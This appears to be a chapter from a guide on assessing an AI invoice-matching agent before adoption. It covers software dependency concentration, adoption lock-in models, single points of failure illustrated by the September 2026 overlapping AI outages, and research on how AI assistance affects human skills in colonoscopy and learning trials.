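*Modeling Dependency-Propagated Ecosystem Impact of Changes in Maintenance Activities* (Tsakpinis, Schwenger and Pretschner, 2026) uses data on 718,750 packages and 2,070,814 dependencies, collected in February 2026 from PyPI, the main registry for the Python language. Each package had a maintenance score from 0 to 10. The researchers multiplied a simulated change in that score by the number of packages affected, counting the package itself and all its direct and indirect dependents. If component 1 in the table fell from 7 to 0, the result would be −7 × 6 = −42. The same fall for component 4 would give −7 × 2 = −14.

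730 packages, or 0.1% of the registry, accounted for 80% of the total effect of raising every package to the top score. Of these, 311 (42.6%) had a single maintainer, although the researchers counted any project in an individual's account as having a single maintainer. The 20,433 packages whose owners had received money through GitHub's sponsorship scheme accounted for only 28% of the effect.

These results come from a model that gives every dependent equal weight and leaves out use outside the registry. The maintenance score reflects only the past 90 days of activity, so a small package that needs no work looks neglected. The concentration is still striking, and a package's owner would see little of it by counting direct dependents.

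### Why growth matters more than the total

If forty processes have used the same accounting program for ten years, all forty belong to the baseline and matter little when assessing a proposal that leaves them alone. A proposal that takes a new component from zero dependents to five changes the firm's position much more, and makes the component harder to change later. Under npm's 2016 rule, an author could realistically write to one dependent before withdrawing a package, but not to thousands.

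New dependents can also attract more. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) describes an imaginary island where cars have just arrived and drivers may use either side of the road. Once one side gets far enough ahead by chance, everyone joins it, whether or not it is better.

In Arthur's model, people arrive one at a time and choose between technologies A and B. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B, but each earlier adopter makes a technology more valuable to the next person. Someone who prefers B will choose A anyway once A's lead is large enough:

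n_A − n_B > (b − a) / s

Here n_A and n_B are the numbers of adopters so far, b and a are what B and A would be worth to this person if nobody else used them, and s is the value that each earlier adopter adds. Suppose B is worth $11 more to this person and each adopter adds $2. The threshold is then 5.5, so this person chooses A once it leads by six adopters. From then on everybody chooses A, so its lead can only grow.

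If the people who prefer A have an equally strong preference, B also wins once it is six ahead. The chance that A wins is then (A's lead + 6) / 12, which is 50% at the start, 75% once A is three ahead and 92% once it is five ahead. The first few adopters therefore have a large effect on the outcome, and the hundredth has none.

Arthur's model fits a firm only loosely, because its adopters can't delay or reverse a decision the way a manager can, and nobody owns the technologies or sets their prices. But in a firm, too, each adoption can make the next one easier. Once one department has connected its software to an agent's output, the next can copy the connection in an afternoon.

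Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, adapts Arthur's model to people who delegate work to AI:

U_A(n_A) = P_A(n_A) / C_A + r · n_A

U_A is the benefit to one person of delegating, and n_A is the number of people who delegate. P_A is the quality of the results, C_A is the effort involved, and r is what each person gains from every additional user. The technologies Arthur describes improve as more people adopt them. But Hila expects the quality of delegated work to decline once adoption passes some level, because errors spread unnoticed and people become worse at judging the output.

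Suppose 10 people delegate, quality is 80, effort is 2 and r is 0.5. The benefit is 80/2 + 5 = 45. If 50 people delegate and quality drops to 60, the benefit is 60/2 + 25 = 55. Delegating has become more attractive even though the work is worse, and a careful person who refuses to delegate falls behind colleagues who don't check. This happens only if r is greater than the quality lost per new user divided by the effort. Here quality falls by half a point per new user, and 0.5/2 = 0.25, which is less than r. If quality fell by more than one point per new user, the benefit would shrink and people would have a reason to stop. Hila's paper is theoretical and has no data on r or on how fast quality falls.

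### When many dependents are a good sign

Components often gain dependents because they work well. Martin (1994), in *OO Design Quality Metrics*, argued that the parts of a system must depend on one another to work together, so some forms of dependency must be desirable. *Dependency Metrics on Packages* sets out a common design rule that components should depend on stable ones. By Martin's definition, a component with many dependents and few dependencies of its own is stable. A firm that treated having many dependents as a fault might end up with five departments each writing its own invoice-matching program, which would be worse than sharing one.

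This is a good objection to a limit on fan-in, but it doesn't make all dependents alike. Some rely on an interface that another supplier could provide, such as a file with agreed columns. Others rely on how one particular operator behaves. Left-pad had both kinds of dependent. Projects that would accept any recent version could use Westland's replacement within ten minutes, while those that needed version 0.0.3 had to wait for npm. For each dependent, then, a reviewer can ask what would have to change if somebody else supplied the same input. (Whether the dependent's own work stops in the meantime is a separate question.)

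Dependence on the format of an AI agent's output is easy to confuse with dependence on the agent's behavior. A payment program may need only an invoice number and the word "approved", which the clerks could supply just as well. But if the agent has always held invoices for part-deliveries, the finance team may come to rely on this even though nobody wrote it down.

### Five new dependents for the invoice agent

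In the running example, nothing depends on the agent today. Suppose the five processes it would feed are the payment run, the monthly accounts, the cash-flow forecast, stock reordering and a scorecard of suppliers' performance. The agent would use four things: the invoices, the orders, the delivery records and the provider's model. Its instability would fall from 4/4 = 1 to 4/9, or 0.44. The firm can now drop the agent without consulting anyone, but after approval it would have to consult the owners of five processes.

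These five aren't the only dependents. The table shows where the agent or a reviewer could find the others, which are invented too.

| Dependent | Where to find it | Observability class |
|---|---|---|
| The five connected processes | The agent's proposed configuration | Readable now |
| The bank report and the purchasing budget, both built from the cash-flow forecast | A map of the firm's systems | Computable from a model |
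| A buyer who copies late deliveries into a private spreadsheet | The access log, then a question to the buyer | Answerable by a person |
| A department that connects to the agent next spring | A later count | Visible only later |

The agent has produced no results yet, so nobody can be copying them. The best available evidence is the access log of the clerks' CSV file, which shows who reads the matching results today. If the buyer opens the file every Monday morning, that looks like a routine, but the log can't show what the buyer does with it. A warehouse manager who gets the figures from the buyer by phone won't appear in any log. If the agent's results went straight to the five processes and nobody updated the CSV file, the buyer and the manager would both be working from old figures.

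The firm should therefore repeat the count after the agent starts, perhaps monthly at first, and compare it with the list it approved. If each program that reads the results has its own sign-in key, the log will show any new ones. A rise from five direct dependents to nine would mean that four departments had made the agent harder to remove, possibly without anyone reviewing the total.

To find people who copy the results by hand, the firm could warn only the owners of the known processes, hold the results back for one morning, and see who else asks about the delay. Payments have a five-day limit, so a few hours' delay should do little harm. The test would miss anyone who needs the results only at the end of the financial year.

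## Single points of failure: the AI outages of 3 September 2026

A high fan-in means many processes are affected when a component fails, but it doesn't show whether anything else could replace that component. A component whose failure alone stops a service is a single point of failure. The usual remedy is a backup, such as an account with a second AI provider, but this helps only if the two providers don't fail together. On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had faults at the same time, so a company that kept one of them as a backup for another could have lost both.

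### What happened on 3 September

The times below are in UTC, seven hours ahead of California. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* gives the start times for Claude and Grok, and Pulsetic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) reproduces Anthropic's status updates. The remaining times come from Tauschek's *Overlapping AI Outages Expose an Enterprise Resilience Gap* (2026).

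| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 13:23 | Errors rise on several Claude models |
| 13:30 | Grok's models begin to fail |
| 13:41 | Anthropic reports that it has identified the cause |
| 14:43 | ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex begin to fail for some users |
| 15:17 | OpenAI applies a fix |
| 15:25 | Only two Claude models still have raised error rates |
| 16:16 | Claude's errors end |
| 16:55 | OpenAI marks its incident as resolved |
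| Shortly after 17:00 | Grok recovers |

All three companies therefore had faults for at least 34 minutes, from 14:43 to 15:17. Google's Gemini may have had trouble too. Tauschek mentions a sharp rise in complaints and failed requests between about 14:45 and 15:15, but Google's public record shows no incident.

Some models kept working. Anthropic listed seven affected models, all from its Mythos, Fable and Opus lines, and called the list exhaustive. Its smaller Sonnet and Haiku models were not on it. The accounts of OpenAI's incident mention only ChatGPT and Codex, so companies whose software connects directly to OpenAI's models through its API may have noticed nothing.

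OpenAI described a routing error, according to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), and Anthropic described an infrastructure issue. SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, blamed an outage at its computing centre in Memphis, Tennessee. Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) reports that the company also apologised to its "impacted compute partners" without naming them. Anthropic rents computing capacity from SpaceXAI, but it had not said whether the Memphis outage caused Claude's errors. Claude's errors were recorded seven minutes before Grok's, but that doesn't rule out the Memphis outage as the cause, because a company may notice a fault some time after it begins.

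Amazon, Microsoft and Google reported no failures of their cloud services that day, and the network company Cloudflare denied any significant disruption, according to ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*. Some users suggested that people who had lost access to Claude and Grok overloaded ChatGPT, which failed more than an hour later. Nobody has confirmed this or established a common cause for the three outages.

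### What user reports can show

Providers decide what to publish on their status pages, so researchers also count complaints from users. The company Ookla analysed 3.72 million problem reports that people in the US sent to its website Downdetector between 1 January 2025 and 16 April 2026. It counted a high-disruption day whenever a service received more than ten times its own median number of daily reports. Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026) gives the results for ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot. Together they had 6 such days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. (A bad day for two services counts twice.)

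Claude had 39 of the quarter's 51 high-disruption days, probably partly because its use had grown. Downdetector received almost no reports about Claude in early 2025, and a steady flow began only in mid-July. If the 195 days before then were the quietest of the 471 that Ookla studied, the median day was only the 41st quietest of the remaining 276. Ten times that day's figure is a fairly low threshold for a service that many more people were using by 2026. ChatGPT had only two high-disruption days in the same quarter, although it had drawn about 68,000 reports on a single day the previous December.

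Growth at Claude can't explain the whole increase, because the other three services had 12 high-disruption days in early 2026, up from at most 6 in early 2025.

Reports from 3 September were uneven as well. *Global AI Blackout* (Tiwari, 2026) reports more than 35,000 US complaints about ChatGPT, though ChatGPT's outage was the shortest of the three. The monitoring company Pulsetic received at most 185 reports an hour about Claude and, according to its *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026), at most 11 an hour about OpenAI's services. The difference between the two sources' counts probably reflects who uses each reporting site more than how bad the outages were.

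User reports can show that many people noticed a problem, and roughly when, sometimes even if the provider never acknowledged it. They are poor evidence of how many requests failed or why. They also miss failures in unattended work, such as an agent matching invoices at night, because no one is there to report the problem to Downdetector.

### Removing one component at a time

A firm can look for its own single points of failure before an outage, using a standard method from reliability engineering that needs only a diagram of the service.

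1. Choose the service and define what counts as stopping it. A help page may have to answer within a minute, while a payroll can wait a day.
2. Draw each component as a point, with an arrow to everything it needs. Note where it needs all of several things and where any one of them is enough.
3. Remove one component, along with everything that can't work without it, and see whether the service continues. Put it back and remove the next. Any component whose removal stops the service is a single point of failure.
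4. Remove the other components in pairs, then in threes if there are few enough. Keep only the smallest sets that stop the service, which engineers call minimal cut sets.
5. Draw the service again as it would be after the proposed change, repeat the removals, and compare the two lists.

Suppose a shop's help page sends customers' questions to AI provider A. Removing either the page or the provider stops the service, so the list has two sets of one component each. The shop then considers adding provider B as a backup, with a gateway that passes each question to whichever provider is working.

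| | Single points of failure | Pairs that stop the service |
|---|---|---|
| Provider A only | Help page, provider A | None |
| Providers A and B, with a gateway | Help page, gateway | Providers A and B |

The shop has as many single points of failure as before, because the gateway has replaced provider A as one of them. This is probably still an improvement, since a gateway is a fairly simple program and the shop can run a spare copy. But the shop would have missed the new weakness if it had counted only its AI providers.

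A service with 20 components has 190 possible pairs, which a computer can check almost instantly, so the result belongs in the class "computable from a model". But if both providers rent their computers from the same cloud company and have no others to use, that company is also a single point of failure, even if the model leaves it out.

### A shared component in Virginia

On 20 October 2025, a fault at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, disrupted ChatGPT, Slack, Snapchat and the software company Atlassian, among others. It began in one AWS region, a group of data centres in northern Virginia. Tauschek traces the fault to DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services rely on.

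Programs find DynamoDB by looking up its address in the domain name system, the internet's address directory. AWS updates its entries there automatically. That day, a race condition (a fault in which the outcome depends on the order in which automatic processes finish) left the region's entry empty, so programs could no longer find the database. The failure then spread to the services that start new servers, distribute network traffic and check users' identities. Backlogs slowed recovery even after DynamoDB returned, and the disruption lasted more than 14 hours.

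A company might use ChatGPT to answer customers and plan to organise its staff over Slack if ChatGPT fails. It buys the two products from different suppliers for different purposes, so its dependency diagram would show no connection between them. It may also have no contract with AWS, and so receive no invoice that would alert it to any dependence on AWS.

Buying from two infrastructure companies doesn't guarantee independence either. In June 2025, Google Cloud copied a faulty settings update around the world within seconds, and many of its services failed for about three hours. Several Cloudflare services also failed because one of Cloudflare's systems stored data with an outside supplier that went down during Google's outage.

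An AI agent cannot easily find the clouds, networks and sign-in services that its suppliers share. Its configuration typically names its model provider but not these shared services, and the suppliers may not disclose them. OpenAI (2026) reported that on 23 July, failed network maintenance at an infrastructure provider disrupted ChatGPT, its API and Codex for much of the day. According to BTW Media, OpenAI had not named the provider while the incident was under way.

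Some connections are public but easy to overlook. Willison (2026) quotes SpaceX's prospectus for its share sale, which discloses that Anthropic has access to computing capacity at two SpaceX sites, Colossus and Colossus II. A reviewer choosing Grok as a backup for Claude could have learned from the prospectus that the two had a supplier in common, but not which Claude models ran at those sites or whether Anthropic could move them elsewhere in an emergency.

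### How often two providers fail together

A common-cause failure occurs when one event disables several components meant to back each other up. Even if only a small share of failures are of this kind, they greatly reduce the value of a backup.

Suppose each of two providers is down 0.5% of the time. This is realistic for a consumer service. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* gives official figures, over 90 days, of 0.36% for ChatGPT and 0.6% for Claude's website. If the failures are independent, both providers are down

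0.005 × 0.005 = 0.000025

of the time, or 0.0025%. That is about 13 minutes a year.

Now suppose a tenth of each provider's downtime comes from events that disable both. With q as the share of time that each provider is down, and f as the fraction of its downtime that is shared, the time that both are down is approximately

f · q + ((1 − f) · q)²

The shared events contribute 0.1 × 0.005 = 0.0005. The rest contributes 0.0045 × 0.0045, or about 0.00002. The total is 0.052%, about twenty times the figure for independent failures.

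| | Time without any provider | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| One provider | 0.5% | 43.8 |
| Two, independent | 0.0025% | 0.2 |
| Two, a tenth of downtime shared | 0.052% | 4.6 |
| Three, the same tenth shared by all | 0.050% | 4.4 |

The second provider still removes about nine-tenths of the downtime. A third adds almost nothing, because nearly all the remaining downtime is shared. The firm would gain more by choosing a backup that has less in common with its main provider. If the shared fraction fell from 10% to 5%, two providers would be down together for 2.4 hours a year instead of 4.6.

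The tenth is an assumption, and nobody outside the providers has the records to estimate the real fraction. The coincidence on 3 September isn't enough to estimate it, or even to tell whether the three outages were related, because how often unrelated outages overlap depends heavily on what counts as an outage. If three providers were each down 0.5% of the time, independently and for three hours at a stretch, all three outages would overlap about once in 900 years. If each had some milder fault 3% of the time, they would overlap about once in four years. Faults may also cluster in working hours, when engineers are changing systems and demand is high, which would make chance overlaps more common.

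Failures can also be linked when systems don't share a data centre. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) cites experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, so multiplying their individual failure rates gives a misleading estimate of how often they all fail at once. A firm that has a second agent check the first would gain little if both misread the same kind of invoice. Products from the same provider are also unreliable backups for each other. OpenAI reported another incident in which a single incompatible configuration update disrupted ChatGPT, its API and Codex together.

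An outage at the main provider can even cause the backup to fail. Tauschek warns that when one service stops, gateways and users redirect their requests to another, and automatic retries multiply those requests. This can happen even if the two providers share no equipment. Some users suspected it had happened on 3 September, and the problem gets worse as more companies adopt the same backup.

### One provider or two for the invoice agent

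For the firm in the running example, matching counts as stopped if losing a component for a working week makes any payment late or leaves some invoices wrongly handled. The outages of 3 September would not have stopped it, because they lasted a few hours during the day in the US, and an agent that missed one night's work could have caught up the next night. A dispute over a bill, a closed account or the provider's bankruptcy could cause a much longer interruption, and none of these would appear in the provider's uptime figures.

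In the table, the firm keeps its invoices, orders and delivery records on a server in its office, and the two providers share nothing. The agent's program is the software that reads those records and sends requests to a model.

| Arrangement | Single points of failure | Larger sets that stop the matching |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Office server | Both clerks |
| Proposal as written | Office server, agent's program, provider | None |
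| Second provider, rules in the first provider's format | Office server, agent's program, first provider | None |
| Second provider, rules in a plain text file | Office server, agent's program | Both providers |
| One provider, clerks and procedure kept available | Office server | Both clerks and the provider; both clerks and the agent's program |

The office server appears in every row, so it's part of the baseline and doesn't count against the proposal. The proposal replaces a set of two, the clerks, with two single points of failure. One clerk can match the 45 invoices that arrive each day, so today the firm can lose either clerk for a week without missing a deadline. After the change, it would miss a deadline if it lost its provider for a week.

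Adding a second provider doesn't fix this by itself. If the learned rules stay in the first provider's memory format, the firm loses them when that provider fails, and at the error rate in the round-trip test it would mishandle about seven invoices a day. If the rules are in a text file, the second provider can use them and take over. The agent's program and any cloud that both providers depend on are still single points of failure.

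Keeping the clerks available helps this firm more than adding a provider, provided the clerks learn the new rules and stay in practice. The work can wait several days, and the clerks and an AI service share few dependencies apart from the office server. A second provider makes more sense for a service that can't wait for a person, such as the shop's help page. *Drei Stunden ohne ChatGPT, Claude und Grok* (Cornelißen, 2026) recommends a smaller model on the firm's own hardware as a backup, but adds that a three-hour outage doesn't justify rebuilding everything.

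The agent can fill in most of this table from its configuration and proposal before anyone approves the proposal. To identify the infrastructure behind the providers, it needs a person to ask them which cloud and region handle the firm's requests, which service checks its sign-in, and whether they could serve the firm from elsewhere. A provider may rent new capacity without telling its customers, so the reviewer should record when each provider answered. The reviewer should also treat an unanswered question as a possible shared component.

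If the firm signs up with a second provider, it can block the first for one night and check whether the invoices still get matched correctly. Because of the five-day limit, a failed test would do little harm. The test would reveal an expired password, a missing rule or a program that never switches over, but not whether both providers rely on the same cloud, because that cloud would still be running normally.

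## Loss of the user's own skills: colonoscopy and the controlled trials

In the running example, keeping the clerks available protects the firm only if they can still match invoices after months away from the work. Unaided performance is how well a person does a task without the AI tool. Some of the best-known evidence that AI can lower it comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera on a flexible tube.

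### Detection rates at four Polish clinics

During a colonoscopy, the doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can develop into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one, and higher rates are associated with better protection against cancer. AI systems can help by marking suspicious spots on the doctor's screen.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish clinics that installed an AI system in late 2021. After that, the date of each examination determined whether the system was on. The researchers compared 795 examinations done without AI in the three months before installation with 648 done without AI in the three months after. They excluded each clinic's first 100 examinations after installation to give the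 doctors time to get used to the system.

The detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The doctors were experienced, each having performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

Several details support the view that the doctors lost some of their skill. The rate fell at all four clinics. The later patients included more men, who tend to have more adenomas, which should have raised the rate. They were also slightly younger, which should have lowered it, but the drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that people who get used to AI prompts become less motivated and less focused without them. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less while using AI to look for growths.

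### Other explanations for the fall

No clinic in the study went without AI throughout, so the study lacks a good baseline for what would have happened anyway. Poland also suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. This let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, including those with AI. The new patients may have differed in ways that nobody recorded. The doctors may also have been more rushed, but the study has no data on how long they spent looking.

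A meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials, cited by Budzyń and colleagues, found that AI raised the detection rate by about 8 percentage points. But at the Polish clinics, the rate with AI was 25.3%, lower than the doctors' rate without it a few months earlier. Either the doctors had lost more skill than the system could make up for, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find. Budzyń and colleagues favour the first explanation and suggest that the earlier trials may have exaggerated AI's benefit, because regular use of AI had also weakened the doctors in the unaided groups.

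Chance may also have played a part. The clinic with the highest starting rate, 39.7%, saw its rate fall by 12.1 points, and an unusually high figure tends to be followed by a more ordinary one even if nothing has changed. Much of the overall fall also came from the five women among the doctors, whose rate went from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 men went from 25.2% to 22.4%. If the women had kept their earlier rate, the overall rate would have been about 26%.

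In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) accept that the doctors changed but question whether the change is harmful. They argue that when a tool reliably handles one part of a job, people practise that part less and may pay more attention to the rest, such as exposing the whole surface of the bowel. They consider this unsafe only if the hospital doesn't preserve the skills it needs when the tool is absent or wrong. In a reply, three of the study's authors described their work as "hypothesis-generating". In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) also treats the result as a signal that needs confirmation.

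### Follow-up studies in Norway and Japan

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

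| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after giving up AI than before using it. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval excludes a loss as large as the Polish estimate, but not a smaller one. The evidence on the less experienced doctors is weaker, because three of them performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase and because the group was still gaining experience, which could have hidden a loss.

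The two studies may not conflict. The Norwegian study did not count small polyps, and the Polish doctors found as many advanced adenomas per examination as before, so any loss may have been limited to small growths. Pedersen and colleagues offer another explanation. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI by the last phase, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. A decline that occurs only while people alternate between aided and unaided work would appear in the Polish study but not in the Norwegian one.

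A Japanese study counts somewhat against this second explanation. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) reports on 4,712 examinations at a centre that had AI in half its rooms for three years. Detection in the rooms without AI did not decline, and doctors who had started with high rates improved further. But Pedersen and colleagues point out that over three years, ordinary learning can hide the effect of AI.

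The evidence is therefore too mixed to treat the 6-point fall as the known effect of giving experienced doctors an AI tool, but it justifies measuring how they perform without the tool.

### Losing a skill, failing to acquire one and trying less hard

People who do worse without a tool than with it haven't necessarily lost any skill, just as people who read badly without their glasses haven't forgotten how to read. In *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, Trattner (2026) calls this difference in performance the tool-removal cost and separates it from the effect of earlier AI use on what a person can do later. To measure that effect, researchers have to compare people's unaided performance with their own earlier results or with the performance of others who spent the time differently.

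Earlier AI use can lower unaided performance in three ways that people often treat as one. An experienced person may lose a skill through lack of practice, which researchers call deskilling. A beginner may never acquire the skill. *When AI performs, what remains?* (Riva, La Rocca and colleagues, 2026) cites another paper's term for this, "never-skilling". Someone who can still do the work may try less hard just after losing the AI's help.

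| Effect | Evidence that could reveal it |
|---|---|
| Losing a skill | Unaided tests of the same experienced people before and after, with a similar group that kept practising |
| Failing to acquire a skill | Random assignment of beginners to learn with or without AI, then an unaided test days or weeks later |
| Trying less hard | Records of skipped work, and a second unaided test after a break or with pay for correct answers |

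The Polish study had before-and-after tests but no group that kept practising without AI. It also can't separate lost skill from lower effort, because a doctor who searches less carefully on days without AI will miss adenomas even if their skill is intact. The difference matters because a reminder might restore effort, while a lost skill needs retraining.

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why deskilling and never-skilling are a particular problem with automation. Bainbridge observed that designers automate the ordinary work and leave people to take over when something goes wrong, so those people get little practice even though the cases they handle are often the hardest. An operator who used to do the work by hand can draw on that experience for some time, but an operator hired after the automation never had it.

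### Trials with beginners

Randomised trials avoid many of the Polish study's problems, because chance decides who gets the AI tool. Bastani and colleagues ran one with nearly 1,000 high-school pupils practising mathematics. According to Riva and colleagues, pupils with unrestricted access to a GPT-4 tutor earned practice grades 48% higher than those without it, but scored 17% lower in an exam after the tutor was removed. These are relative differences, so if the other pupils averaged 60 marks in the exam, those who had used the tutor averaged about 50. A version of the tutor that gave hints but withheld solutions largely prevented the harm.

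Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, had 52 software developers learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without an AI assistant. On a quiz taken afterwards without AI, those who had used the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%. According to Anthropic's account of the trial, the gap was widest on debugging questions. The assistant's users took about 23 minutes to finish the task and the others about 25, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

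None of these developers knew the library beforehand, so the 17-point gap means that the assistant's users learned less, rather than lost a skill. Bastani and colleagues' pupils were also still learning, and their exam results are most naturally read as a failure to acquire a skill. Neither trial provides much evidence about people like the firm's clerks, who already know the work.

AI can also help beginners learn. Riva and colleagues describe a randomised experiment by Contractor and Reyes in which undergraduates used ordinary AI tools to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay about it. They then scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on an unaided test than students who had studied without AI. A week later they still had an advantage, which was larger for students who had asked the AI to explain ideas than for those who had asked it to write for them. But the students chose how to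 use the AI, so this difference may be due to more interested students asking for explanations.

Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found a similar result in colonoscopy. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, they link training with AI to better later examinations by the same doctors. They used existing records from only six doctors, so this is much weaker evidence than a randomised trial.

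### Giving up sooner when the help disappears

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments that bear more directly on effort. In the largest, the researchers analysed the results of 585 adults who solved fraction problems. After a short pretest, 308 had an AI assistant for the next 11 problems, while the other 277 worked alone. The assistant already had the solutions, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone the same three problems.

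Participants who had used the assistant solved 71% of these problems, compared with 77% for the other group. They also skipped 10%, compared with 7%, though this difference could easily be due to chance. Even if participants would have solved every problem they skipped, the extra skipping would explain only about half of the 6-point gap. The rest came from wrong answers, which could reflect carelessness or less recent practice than the other group had. Participants had solved at least one simple fraction problem in the pretest, and they are very unlikely to have forgotten how within a quarter of an hour.

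An earlier version of the experiment produced a much larger gap, with solve rates of 57% for people who had used the assistant and 74% for the unaided group. It excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, which removed weak participants from the unaided group but kept equally weak ones who had copied the assistant's answers. The pretest fixed this flaw. A third experiment tested reading comprehension, and its final analysis included 168 participants. Those who had used the assistant answered 76% of the final questions correctly, compared with 89% for the unaided group, and skipped significantly more of them.

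In the experiment with 585 people, the way participants used the assistant seemed to matter.

| Reported use of the assistant | Participants | Later problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly for answers | 189 | 65% |
| For hints or clarification | 82 | 76% |
| Not at all | 37 | 89% |

The three groups had done about equally well in the pretest, but participants chose their own way of working, so those who ignored the assistant may have cared more about the task. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison may not show cause and effect. They also tested everyone immediately, so they don't know whether the participants would still have done worse the next day.

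### Trials that found little or no harm

Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, found no harm in a larger trial. They asked 1,174 adults in Argentina to read several documents about an invented business problem and answer an email from their boss about it, some with an AI assistant and others without. Then, without AI, everyone explained the cause of the problem and answered questions about the documents.

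The assistant greatly improved the emails, and after it was removed, its users did no worse than the other participants. Among less educated participants, those who had used the assistant did 0.171 standard deviations better than those who had not. For more educated participants, the advantage was smaller and could have been due to chance. The assistant's users did best afterwards if they had both used it intensively and put sustained effort into the task themselves.

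The final test may partly explain why these results differ from Liu and colleagues'. Cruces and colleagues asked about the case that participants had just studied, so someone who had read a good AI explanation could repeat it. Liu and colleagues set new problems. Pay may also have mattered. The Argentine participants could earn up to about $18 depending on their performance, including in the unaided part, while Liu and colleagues paid the same for right and wrong answers. If pay did matter, some of the harm in the fraction experiments came from lower effort.

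*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) studied 124 people who solved logic puzzles before, during and after a period in which some could ask for AI help. Each puzzle was to put six objects in the right order, and each request revealed the position of one object. In the final period, without AI, people who had asked for help placed 3.42 objects correctly per minute, compared with 3.86 for those who had never asked.

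Asking for help may not have caused this gap, because people who found the puzzles difficult may have been more likely to ask. Wu and colleagues did randomise access to help and its price, which allows a fairer comparison. In the final period, the groups with no help, cheap help and expensive help were equally accurate, but the group with cheap help took 112 seconds a puzzle, against 92 for the group with none. This difference is consistent with cheap help slowing people slightly.

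### Evidence from months of use

Few studies follow people for longer than a few weeks. Riva and colleagues describe a field experiment by Autor and colleagues with 133 patent lawyers, some of whom had an AI drafting tool. After three months, all the lawyers did a different task without AI. Those who had used the tool did better on average, but the advantage was concentrated among senior lawyers. Junior lawyers had gained more than senior ones while drafting with the tool, but showed no average gain without it. Riva and colleagues also report that customer-support agents kept part of their higher productivity when their AI assistant went down. The assistant had learned from the company's best agents, so the others may have picked up better ways to handle a conversation by using it.

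Evidence from schools is less encouraging. Trattner cites a working paper in which Strömberg and colleagues followed 26,811 Chinese secondary pupils over 30 months. After pupils took up AI, their homework scores rose and their scores in closed-book exams fell. Pupils were not randomly assigned to AI, so the estimate is valid only if adopters' scores would otherwise have changed in the same way as other pupils' scores.

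Trattner also cites research from aviation, which has a longer history with automation. Casner and colleagues found that airline pilots in automated cockpits had let some rarely practised skills decline, most noticeably mental skills such as navigating and recalling procedures. These skills are probably a closer parallel to invoice matching than colonoscopy is, because the clerks' work is also largely remembering rules and deciding which one applies.

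These studies measure different skills in different people, and none tracks experienced office workers who have handed an entire task to an agent. An agent therefore has no reliable figure for how much skill its user would lose in a year.

### What the invoice agent can find out beforehand

The agent can check whether its proposal would take away the clerks' practice. The two clerks now match 900 invoices a month, and under the proposal they would match none. Both numbers are "readable now", in the CSV file and the proposal. The agent can also check which parts of the work the clerks would stop doing. The proposal takes over both copying figures from invoices into the table and deciding what to do about a part-delivery. If it took over only the copying, the clerks would type less but still make those decisions.

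It also matters whether anyone has said they want to learn. Suppose a trainee in the accounts office tells the agent, "I'd like to understand how these are matched." An agent that only returns the finished matches would complete the task but defeat the trainee's purpose. It could instead let the trainee try first and offer a hint, an approach that the results from Bastani and colleagues support. If nobody has mentioned learning, the agent can ask.

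A clerk may be happy never to match another invoice, but the firm still needs someone who can. A manager therefore has to decide whether to keep the skill in the firm and how much of it is worth paying for. The manager should also consider future employees, because if both clerks leave within two years, their successors will never have matched invoices by hand. The firm will then have the never-skilling problem even if the current clerks forget nothing.

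The loss is "visible only later", but the firm has to start measuring before the agent takes over. A manual drill at that point gives the firm a baseline for later drills, though it is little evidence of whether the fallback will survive. The firm could use 60 past invoices that need one of the special rules, which would take ten hours at ten minutes each. Easy invoices would be a poor test, because the clerks would probably get nearly all of them right even after a year.

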